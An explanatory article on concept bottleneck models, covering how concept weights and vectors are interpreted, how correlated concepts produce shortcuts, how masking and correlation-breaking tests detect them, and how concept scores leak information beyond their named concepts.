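# Correlated Concepts in Concept-Based Explanations: Genuine Relations, Arbitrary Mixtures and the Tests That Separate Them

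## Concept-based models and what their weights are supposed to mean

A concept-based model is a neural network that explains its predictions through concepts, which in this literature are named properties such as "grey wing", "striped" or "bone spur". An annotator can usually mark a concept as present or absent in an image. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a label through intermediate numbers that have no assigned meaning. A concept-based model has a middle layer whose numbers stand for concepts, and it computes the label from those numbers.

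The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. Researchers used models of this sort to recognise faces and animals around 2009, until end-to-end networks became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of a modern network to have one neuron per concept and trained those neurons to match the annotators' labels.

Their bird classifier takes a photograph, x, as input. A concept predictor, g, turns it into 112 scores for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and a label predictor, f, uses these scores to choose among 200 species. The prediction is f(g(x)), and the model is called a bottleneck because f receives information about the photograph only through the scores. For the birds, f is a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each species. For each species, it multiplies every score by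 its weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the largest total. The layer has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, which a person could in principle read.

Two losses drive the training. The concept loss measures how far each score lies from the annotator's label, and the task loss measures how wrong the species prediction is. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

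- An independent bottleneck trains g on photographs and f on the true concept labels, and the two parts only meet at test time.
- A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces.
- A joint bottleneck trains everything at once and minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number the developer picks. As λ shrinks to zero, the model turns back into an ordinary network.

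On the birds, the joint version misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 24.0% for the independent version, 24.3% for the sequential one and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck versions got about 3% of the concept labels wrong. The concept layer reduces accuracy somewhat, and joint training recovers most of the difference because it lets the task loss change the concept scores. Anything that helps to separate species may then enter the score for "grey wing", whether or not it has to do with grey wings. Researchers call this leakage.

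### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one at test time and then predicts the class again. For example, if glare in a photograph gives "black wing" a low score, a birdwatcher who can see that the wing is black can correct it. Running f again on the corrected list may then change the predicted species. This is useful because naming the colour of a wing is much easier than naming the species. Users can also change concept values in the same way to ask "what if" questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing the size from medium to large and leaving everything else the same may change the prediction from crow to raven.

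Many of the 112 bird concepts encode the same property (wing is red, wing is black), so Koh and colleagues corrected all the wing colours together, as a single answer from the expert. In the sequential and joint models, f takes unbounded scores as input, so they could not replace a score with 1 or 0. Instead, they set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They left a concept unchanged if the relevant part of the bird was out of view.

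Interventions can help a lot. Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two of the ten cut its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint version with a very small λ, the concept labels hardly counted, and putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. That model's concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats "intervenability", or whether accuracy rises as an expert corrects more concepts, as a working test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

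An intervention changes a number inside the model without changing anything in the world. If swelling is a good predictor of arthritis but does not cause it, correcting the swelling score would still improve the predicted grade.

### Three quantities behind one name

People use "concept weights" for at least three different quantities. They are easiest to tell apart in a post-hoc concept model, which is a concept bottleneck on top of a frozen, already trained network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it roughly as follows. The frozen network turns an image into an activation vector a, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each concept i has a vector vᵢ of the same length. The concept's score, and then the score for class k, are

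sᵢ = (a · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

class score = Σᵢ wₖᵢ sᵢ + bₖ

The concept vector vᵢ is the detector. It is a direction in the network's activations, and the score measures how far the image lies along it. From the vector's name, a user infers that a high score means the picture contains a grey wing, and can easily assume without noticing that nothing else raises the score. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that labelling a vector "striped" implies that the label describes everything the vector encodes, when the vector may encode both striped and red.

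The class weight wₖᵢ comes one step later, in the final layer, and sets how much the score for concept i counts towards class k. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 on "grey wing" and 0.2 on "red head", and the gull class has weights of 2 and −1 for them. The two concepts then contribute 1.8 and −0.2 to the total for gull. Users read class weights as showing what the model relies on. In examples from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the class "rose" is linked to flower, thorns and red, and a skin-lesion model links malignancy to blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks, which fits the medical literature. They propose that experts edit any weights that make no sense. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) draw the weights as bands of varying width running from concepts to classes such as "orange" and "lemon", and keep only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class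 so that a person can follow the diagram.

A class weight multiplies a concept score, so any doubt about what the concept vector represents also applies to what the weight means. If the thorns score doesn't track thorns, a large weight on "thorns" doesn't mean the model relies on them.

Users can also compare two concept vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, call the full set of a model's concept vectors its concept basis, but warn that these vectors need not be independent, unlike those of a basis in linear algebra. They expect the vector for "yellow head" to lie nearer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". A user who sees such a pattern infers that the model has learned a relation between the concepts. But neither of the two losses requires the pattern.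 The similarities are a by-product of learning to detect concepts and predict classes, and how much they mean is an open question.

### Where concept vectors come from

The concept activation vector, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), is the oldest of the methods in common use. An analyst collects images that show the concept (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random images, runs both through a trained network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Even a set of images with nothing in common yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the fit 500 times against different random images and kept only the concepts whose effect on the class was consistent.

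Concept embedding models learn their vectors during training. For each image, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute two embeddings per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". They mix the two by weighting the "present" embedding by p, the predicted probability that the concept is present, and the "absent" embedding by 1 − p. If p is 0.1, an expert who knows that the concept is present can intervene by setting p to 1, which replaces the mixture with the "present" embedding. Because these embeddings differ from image to image, Raman and colleagues average them over all training images that contain the concept to get a single vector for it.

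Post-hoc projection uses an already trained network without changing it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned concept activation vectors from 50 pairs of images per concept, often from a different dataset, projected the network's activations onto them and trained only the final layer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to obtain these vectors, such as subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, or factorising the activations into directions and naming them afterwards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' skin-lesion model, which used eight concepts, scored 0.947 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On the 100 everyday classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. A hybrid version recovers most of that loss by adding a direct path from the activations to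 the classes, but the concept weights then account for only part of the prediction.

Image-text models remove the need for labelled examples. CLIP, the usual choice, maps pictures and captions into one shared space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues also have the language model GPT-3 write the list of concepts. They then train a projection from the network's activations so that each concept's score tracks how well CLIP matches the image to the phrase, and drop the concepts that fit badly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts the concept vectors from CLIP first, using a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few directions), and then has a multimodal language model name each one from the images that score highest on it.

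These methods differ in what justifies the name given to each concept. The original bottleneck models rely on human annotators. Methods that use CLIP rely on how that network has learned to match images with words. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that systematic mistakes, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together, are the harmful ones, because random mistakes can cancel out. Using human labels from another dataset avoids that problem, but a concept may look different there than in the images the model has to classify.

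### The datasets

CUB, one of five datasets that come up repeatedly, contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 312 annotated attributes, of which researchers normally use 112. The annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets "black wing". Two birds of the same species therefore have identical concept labels in training, and how often concepts occur together depends entirely on which species are included and how many photographs each one has.

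In the coloured digits dataset, each of the ten handwritten digits always appears in its own colour. This gives twenty concepts and a known right answer, because the concept most closely related to "digit 2" should be the colour of the 2s. dSprites consists of simple objects that vary in shape, size, position and orientation. Raman and colleagues sampled ten combinations of these attributes, and the concepts are only weakly correlated, so there is less for a model to find.

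*CheXpert* (2019) describes the medical dataset, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations drawn from the radiology reports. Raman and colleagues use 13 of these as concepts and predict the remaining one, which records that nothing was found. Some of the relations between concepts reflect hospital care as much as anatomy. For example, patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices.

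Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the experimenter decides which colours, shapes and textures may occur together and which of them define a class. To check what similarity between concept vectors reflects, they trained three networks, each on a different version of the data. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. They showed a small one when only triangles could be red, and were almost the same when red and triangle always occurred together.

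The version in which only triangles could be red also produced a misleading explanation. Nicolson and colleagues took the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour, and measured how often a small push along a concept vector raised the score for that class. By this measure, "red" appeared important. Yet the network had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, and it could hardly have done so by relying on red, since triangles came in other colours too. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a small contribution from red, but the likelier explanation is that the "red" vector also partly represented "triangle".

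With Elements, the experimenter can catch this because she wrote the class rule herself. For birds and X-rays nobody has the rule, and accuracy is a poor substitute. Schmalwasser and colleagues warn that accuracy cannot separate meaningful concepts from scores that merely predict the class, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise holds that a model can predict accurately even when its concept scores do not match their names. Checking the scores directly, or intervening on them, requires correct concept labels for the task, and post-hoc models exist largely because those labels are missing. If two bird classifiers are equally accurate and print the same words, "grey wing" and "hooked beak", beside each answer, some other test is needed to show whether only one of them uses the concepts.

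## Correlation between concepts and genuine relations between them

Two concepts are correlated in a dataset if the presence of one changes the odds of finding the other, as with grey wings and grey tails in the bird photographs. Anyone with the concept labels can count how often the two appear together, but the count doesn't show why they do. That reason determines whether the correlation will still hold in new photographs.

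Five kinds of relation can lie behind a correlation:

- Mutual exclusion: both concepts cannot be present in the same thing. A beak that is black all over is not white. This follows from the meaning of the words, so no new photograph can break it.
- Implication: one concept cannot be present without the other. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, black entails dark. The relation runs one way, since a dark bird may be brown.
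- Shared cause: a third factor produces both concepts, and neither affects the other. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) gives the everyday case of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and the number of sunburns. A bird's species does the same for its wings and tail. Painting the wing would leave the tail as it was.
- Cause and effect: changing one concept changes the other, but not the reverse. Fluid around a lung can press on it until part of it collapses, and both conditions are among the observations in CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset.
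- Mere co-occurrence: the two appear together because of how somebody collected the data. Lung lesions and support devices go together in CheXpert because its X-rays come from hospital patients. A screening clinic would see plenty of lesions without a device anywhere in the picture.

It is not always clear whether two concepts share a cause or merely co-occur. Severe illness could count as a shared cause of lesions and devices. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) attributes the correlation between "bald" and "beard" to sampling bias, but being an adult man makes both more likely in any sample. Settling such cases requires knowledge about men or hospitals that the labels don't contain.

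### Why a table of co-occurrences is not enough

Take an invented collection of 1,000 birds. In it, 300 birds have grey wings, 300 have grey tails and 270 have both (own arithmetic, here and wherever these birds return):

| | Grey tail | No grey tail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wings | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No grey wings | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

At least three different processes could produce this table and its correlation coefficient of 0.86. First, a third of the birds may belong to grey species, in which the wings and the tail are each grey nine times in ten, independently of each other, while no other birds have any grey. Then 30% of all the birds have grey wings, and 27% have both grey wings and a grey tail. Second, wing colour may affect tail colour, turning the tail grey in 270 of the 300 birds with grey wings. Third, the two colours may be unrelated in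 the wild, but the photographer mostly kept photos of birds whose wings and tails matched.

Mutual exclusion and implication each leave a cell of the table empty, since no beak is both black and white and no bird is black without being dark. But an empty cell doesn't establish either relation, because the dataset may just happen to contain no such case. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) computed correlations between 43 concepts for German traffic signs. "Blue main colour" and "red border" had one of the strongest negative correlations, much as "small" and "medium-sized" do for birds. No bird can be both small and medium-sized, but Germany's no-stopping sign is blue with a red border. "Octagonal" and "stop" had one of the strongest positive correlations, because a traffic regulation makes stop signs octagonal.

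Koh and colleagues assigned CUB's concept labels by majority vote within each species, which adds correlation between concepts. If most photographs of a species show males, the females are labelled with the males' plumage, and a bird photographed from the front is given a tail colour even if its tail isn't visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Because the labels are constant within a species, concepts that vary between photographs look more strongly correlated than they are.

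One needs more than the table to tell the relations apart. The meanings of the words are enough to identify exclusion and implication. For the other relations, one has to change either concept and see what happens to the other, or find a second dataset that was put together differently.

### The concept shortcut

A detector takes a concept shortcut when it uses evidence for one concept to predict another that usually accompanies it. Suppose a "grey tail" detector, trained on the 1,000 birds, responds only to grey on the wings. It is right about the 270 birds that have both grey wings and grey tails and the 670 that have neither, so it is 94% accurate on these birds.

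Now suppose wings and tails become independent, with each still grey in 30% of birds. The expected counts are 90 birds with both (30% of 300) and 490 with neither (70% of 700). The same detector is now correct for 580 birds, or 58%, while always answering "no grey tail" would be correct for 70%. The detector gives a high score to 30% of the birds with grey tails and to 30% of those without, so its output no longer gives any information about tails.

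An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because it comes from the same collection as the training set and has the same correlation, so the result is again 94%. The shortcut also distorts the class weights. If the "grey wing" and "grey tail" scores both come from the wing, the final layer counts the wing twice.

The output of such a detector also carries more information about the wing than the true tail label would, which is one form of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage and shortcuts should be kept separate, since shortcuts occur in deep networks in general, with or without concepts.

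Two obvious tests can reveal a shortcut. One is to hide the tail and see whether the "grey tail" score changes. The other is to measure the detector's accuracy on only the 60 mismatched birds, all of which it gets wrong. Researchers have tried both tests on real detectors.

### Hiding the part that shows the concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) first used saliency maps, a weaker test than hiding parts of the image. These maps mark the pixels that contribute most to a score, and they drew them for bottleneck models trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", they averaged separate maps for solid, spotted and striped, and the result covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried picked out the leg. All the photographs were training images on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly.

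The independent bottleneck had the same problem as the joint one. Its concept predictor receives no signal from the species loss, so training on the concept labels must be enough to cause the problem. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, without a count of how often the problem occurs, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

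Removing the part from the image is a more direct test. Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still gave high scores to concepts describing the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these scores stayed high even after they removed the whole head.

That was one bird. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a similar test on whole datasets. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, and say that a model respects locality if only those pixels affect the concept's score. CUB records where each body part is, so they could black out a disc around one part, sparing any pixels that lay closer to another part. They measured how much a concept's score changed when they covered its own part and when they covered an unrelated one. They did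 the same on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change:

| Dataset and model | Own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |
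| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept by a spread of possible vectors instead of a single one, to express uncertainty. For birds, which part is covered makes almost no difference. In one example, blacking out the tail leaves the prediction for tail colour unchanged, and the paper concludes that the models infer it from the head or body. On COCO the standard bottleneck does somewhat better, perhaps because it is harder to infer a spoon from a bowl than a bird's tail from its head.

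Sensitivity to the wrong pixels doesn't prove a shortcut, though, and the best evidence for this comes from the same study. Raman and colleagues also trained models on simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions, where the shape in one position gives no information about the others. The models reached perfect accuracy, yet the most damaging changes the experimenters could find outside a concept's own position shifted its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Since these pictures contain no correlation to exploit, part of what locality tests detect must be the general fragility of deep networks under adversarial changes to the input. The masking results are harder to explain that way, because in those tests the score hardly changes when the concept's own evidence is removed.

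Later tests on birds agree with the masking results. Saralajew and colleagues cite two. In one, most concepts failed to point to the right body part, whichever of eight standard networks the bottleneck was built on. In the other, the scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87–90% of their value after the experimenters deleted the concept's region. For their own audit, Saralajew and colleagues built a bottleneck that computes each score from a single small patch of the photograph, so they could trace every score to its patch. After they trained it on species-level labels, its scores for body, wing and tail concepts came from the head, presumably because a patch of the head is enough to identify the species.

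Saralajew and colleagues point out that because the labels are set by species, a model that recognises the species could look up all 112 and get every one right without checking any of them in the picture. They add that a detector that reports what each photograph shows would match these labels only about 82% of the time, so anything well above that must come from recognising the species. By that standard, the original bottlenecks' 97% concept accuracy suggests that they rely on the species. The argument is somewhat too strong, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, and where that worker made a mistake the species-level label may well be correct. But agreement rises only to about 84% when Saralajew and colleagues keep just the annotations that workers felt sure of, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

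### Breaking the correlation

The other way to detect a shortcut is to test on photographs where only one of two concepts is present. Heidemann and colleagues did this for pairs of bird concepts, and compared the results with those on photographs where both concepts were present or both absent. If each detector responds to its own concept, it should be equally accurate on both sets. This was roughly true for weakly correlated pairs, but accuracy on photographs with only one of the concepts fell as the correlation rose, and was lowest for the 119 pairs with a correlation above 0.6.

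The results for traffic signs were less clear. Only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough mismatched signs to test. This is a basic weakness of the method, because stronger correlations leave fewer cases that can expose a shortcut. For the numerals 1 and 2, which had a correlation of 0.64, the split suggested that the model had learned "1" properly and "2" badly. But erasing the 1 from the pictures barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The authors suspect that other correlated features were involved, which pairwise comparisons would miss.

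For a cleaner experiment, they generated 10,000 images, each showing two to four solid shapes out of six kinds, and controlled how often any two kinds appeared together. They trained detectors on correlated images and tested them on uncorrelated ones. The first pair was the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Correlation did not affect the torus detector at any level. The icosphere detector got worse once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations with less training data.

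They then repeated this for all fifteen pairs at a correlation of 1. When the torus and icosphere always appeared together in training, the torus detector was right 99.5% of the time on the uncorrelated test, but the icosphere detector was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than chance. The network seems to have learned to find the ring and used it to detect both shapes. Detectors for shapes with distinctive features, like the torus and the cone, usually stayed accurate. Sometimes both detectors in a pair lost accuracy. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, their detectors scored 66.1% and 78.4%.

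Correlation between two concepts could also worsen detection of a third. When cubes always came with toruses, the detector for cylinders fell to 77.2%, probably because the network would normally have used the same features for cubes and cylinders, which look somewhat alike. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder detector by 21 points but left the cube detector at 44%.

They compared all their measures on one model, trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89. Accuracy on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation as the training set, did not reveal a problem, but the mismatched images, the removal test and the saliency maps all did.

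These are artificial solids, and their correlations are stronger than those between most pairs of bird concepts. *SUB* (2025) applies the idea to birds, with 38,400 synthetic images covering 768 new combinations of a bird and an attribute. Concept bottleneck models failed to generalise to combinations they hadn't seen, even though they had seen each of the concepts. General image-text models had the same weakness to a lesser degree, so the problem is not confined to CUB's labels, though those labels may make it worse.

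Correlation between concepts also affects concept vectors extracted from an ordinary classifier. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that when two attributes tend to occur together in photographs of men, their vectors become entangled. Moving along one vector to add its attribute to an image may therefore add the other attribute too. The proposed remedy is to push the vectors towards right angles after training.

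### What makes shortcuts more or less likely

A theorem in the locality study shows how little a detector may need its own concept. Suppose a model already knows some other concepts perfectly, and s of them give clues to the concept in question. Each clue turns up in at least a share β of the images and is right at least 1 − α of the time when it does. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

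α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the probability that none of the clues is present, assuming they occur independently. With ten clues that are each present in 30% of images and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8% (own arithmetic). With 112 bird concepts, there are plenty of clues. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. Experiments like those with the torus are needed to test whether training produces it.

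More varied combinations of concepts seem to help. Raman and colleagues trained models on 25% to 100% of the combinations in each dataset and measured how far a concept's score could differ between two images with the same label for it. With half of the combinations, the difference fell to 0.06 for the triangles and squares and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. However, they reduced the number of combinations by discarding images, so the models with less variety also had less data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) similarly concludes, using a new synthetic dataset, that a bottleneck can learn to use the right parts of the image if the concept annotations are accurate and the combinations vary a lot.

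If the data can't be changed, training can still give more weight to the images that break the correlation. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on images that contained only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised the icosphere detector's score on uncorrelated images from 71.9% to 80.6%, still well below its score without any correlation. The method can't help at a correlation of 1, because no image then contains only one of the shapes.

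### The case for using correlations

So far, correlation has appeared only as a source of error, but it is also information that people use all the time. A birdwatcher who sees grey wings on a bird half hidden by a branch will expect a grey tail, and in the invented collection she would be right nine times in ten. It would be odd to require a model to ignore this information.

In a 2024 paper on relations between concepts, Raman and colleagues show the benefit with an experiment on the coloured digits. They varied how often a digit appeared in its own colour, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and gave the remaining digits random colours. They trained concept embedding models on each version. As the percentage rose, the models predicted both the concepts and the class more accurately, and interventions worked better. They explain that a model can then work out the digit from both its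 shape and its colour.

Work on interventions supports this. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a dangerous form of lung failure, finds that correcting correlated clinical concepts together fixes more wrong diagnoses than correcting them one at a time. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the statistical relations between concepts to update the rest whenever an expert corrects one, which raises both concept and class accuracy. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does something similar with a model that represents the correlations explicitly.

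In the locality study, Raman and colleagues dispute the view that ignoring locality is a benefit. They grant that using correlated features may make a detector more accurate, but object that its score then no longer reflects whether the concept is present, which was the reason for having a concept layer.

This complaint is compatible with the 2024 paper, even though that paper shares three of the same authors and criticises concept-based models for failing to capture known relations, such as the one between grey wings and grey tails. A model can represent that grey wings and grey tails go together and still determine the colour of a visible tail from the tail itself. The intervention methods work in roughly this way. They apply the correlation explicitly, after the detectors have produced their scores, and a user can switch it off.

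### When does using a correlation become a shortcut?

A reasonable criterion is how the model scores a concept when the two sources of evidence disagree. If the tail is clearly visible and brown, the "grey tail" score should be low, whatever colour the wings are. If the tail is hidden or blurred, the model can reasonably infer its colour from the wings. Using the correlation is legitimate as long as clear evidence about the named concept can override it; otherwise it is a shortcut.

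In the invented collection, a bird with grey wings has odds of 9 to 1 of having a grey tail. Suppose the photograph clearly shows a brown tail, and that such a view is 1,000 times more likely if the tail is not grey. The odds become 9 to 1,000, so the score for a grey tail should be about 0.01. If the photograph shows only a brownish blur, which is twice as likely if the tail is not grey, the odds become 9 to 2 and the score should be about 0.82. A detector with the shortcut gives both birds 0.9 (own arithmetic throughout).

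Using one concept to infer another that isn't visible is only as safe as the relation between them. Black will always imply dark, and birds of the same species will continue to have matching wings and tails, but the link between lesions and support devices may not hold at another hospital. The user should also be able to tell when a score is a guess based on another concept. A birdwatcher can say that she didn't see the tail and is going by the wings, but a score of 0.82 for a tail concept looks the same whether the model based it on the tail or the wings.

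The torus and icosphere models can be judged by this criterion because the uncorrelated test images include clearly visible icospheres without a torus, and the detector gets many of them wrong. Models trained on the original coloured digits cannot be judged this way because each digit always appears in its own colour. A "digit 2" detector that uses only shape and one that uses only colour would both be perfectly accurate on every training and test image, so no way of splitting the images would reveal a difference. Judging by the experiments with solid shapes, a network probably learns whichever feature is easier, and colour is easier than handwritten shape.

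In the versions with less than full agreement, some digits have the wrong colour, and the scores for those digits would show whether the detectors follow shape or colour. If 80% of 10,000 test digits keep their own colour and the rest get one of ten colours at random, about 1,800 will have the wrong colour (own arithmetic). Raman and colleagues report accuracy over all the digits, and the rise they found fits both a model that weighs shape and colour sensibly and one that increasingly relies on colour alone. At 100% agreement, no digit has the wrong colour, so testing this would require changing some colours, for example by painting a 2 in the colour of the 7s.

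## Leakage: concept scores that carry more than the named concept

The "grey tail" detector that responds only to grey wings leaks information about wings, and mutual information measures how much. The mutual information of two quantities A and B, written I(A; B), is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent, and 1 bit if knowing A settles a yes-or-no question about B whose two answers were otherwise equally likely.

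In the invented collection of 1,000 birds, the true "grey tail" label carries 0.56 bits of information about whether the wings are grey, because grey wings and grey tails usually occur together. The shortcut detector's output carries 0.88 bits, which is enough to determine whether the wings are grey in every case. The extra 0.32 bits are leakage (own arithmetic).

Espinosa Zarlenga separates two forms. Here Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of concept i, Cᵢ is the true label and Y is the class:

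- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation of concept i carries more information about another concept, j, than the true label of i does.
- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation carries more information about the class than the true label does.

Both definitions use the true label as the yardstick, so a correlation that exists in the data doesn't count as leakage.

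A shortcut can occur without leakage. In the original coloured digits, a "digit 2" detector may look only at colour and output 1 or 0. The true label already determines whether the digit has that colour, so the output adds no information. A detector can leak while getting every concept right, and inaccurate detectors need not leak. One that looks at the tail but gives the wrong answer at random for one photograph in five carries less information about everything than the true label does.

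### How one score can carry a hidden message

Suppose four bird species are equally common. Pigeons and gulls have grey wings, and crows and cardinals don't. A "grey wing" detector gives every crow 0.1, every cardinal 0.2, every pigeon 0.8 and every gull 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.5 always classifies the wings correctly. The true label carries 1 bit of information about the species because it halves the number of candidates, but the score carries 2 bits because it identifies the species.

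A linear layer can use the extra bit. Let the crow, cardinal, pigeon and gull classes have weights of −30, −10, 10 and 30 on the score, plus constants of 0, −3, −13 and −30. The class totals are then as follows (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this example):

| Bird | Score | Crow total | Cardinal total | Pigeon total | Gull total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.1 | −3 | −4 | −12 | −27 |
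| Cardinal | 0.2 | −6 | −5 | −11 | −24 |
| Pigeon | 0.8 | −24 | −11 | −5 | −6 |
| Gull | 0.9 | −27 | −12 | −4 | −3 |

The right species has the largest total in every row, even though the model's only concept cannot distinguish a pigeon from a gull. The class weights are now misleading, because they suggest that grey wings count three times as much towards "gull" as towards "pigeon", when the difference only serves to decode the species from the score's decimals.

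An expert looks at the pigeon, confirms that its wings are grey and replaces 0.8 with 1. The totals become −30, −13, −3 and 0, and the model classifies the pigeon as a gull. The expert was right about the wings, but her correction erased the information the model was using.

The concept loss does push 0.8 towards 1, but in a joint model with a small λ the task loss outweighs it.

### Leakage without joint training

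Keeping the task loss away from the concept scores is not enough to prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using data split equally between the two. The model had only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed all fours and fives from the data. Every true concept label was therefore "absent", and a classifier working from those labels could do no better than 50%. They trained the model sequentially, so the task loss never reached the concept scores, yet the model was right 69% of the time.

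Their explanation is that a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so the scores preserve some of the arrangement of the images. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main axis along which the digits vary, and that axis alone separates odd from even with 86% accuracy. The set-up is extreme, since a detector trained without any fours can hardly have learned the concept.

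They got a similar result with concepts that were relevant to the task, using artificial data with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Accuracy in predicting the class was 74.5% from the true concept labels, 95.9% from the predicted concept scores and 99.3% from the raw features. When they squashed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy from the scores fell to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depended partly on a technical choice unrelated to the concepts.

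Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't remove all the surplus information, because enough yes-or-no labels together locate an image fairly well even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also created concepts by drawing random planes through the space of images and labelling each image by the side it fell on, which makes the concept layer a kind of random projection. With one such concept, a classifier distinguished odd digits from even ones with 56% accuracy using yes-or-no labels and 59% using scores. With 100 concepts, it reached 78% using labels and 92% using scores.

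#### Missing concepts

Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are whether each number is positive. If only two of these concepts are known, the answer is certain when they agree, which happens half the time, and is otherwise a 50/50 guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75% (own arithmetic). A joint bottleneck with labels for only those two concepts scored above 90%.

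They then checked whether the two concept scores carried information about the missing third concept, using AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare neuron to capture the missing concept and keep it out of the named scores didn't work. The neuron's AUC for that concept varied widely between runs, at 0.4 ± 0.4. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, though the concepts were independent by design.

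#### Removing the correlations

Concept whitening is a training method that forces a model's internal dimensions to be uncorrelated and aligns some of them with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues used it to train a model to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4, aligning two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2". The model passed the standard checks for purity. But uncorrelated dimensions can still carry a lot of information about each other, and a small network given any single dimension could predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3, with over 95% accuracy each time.

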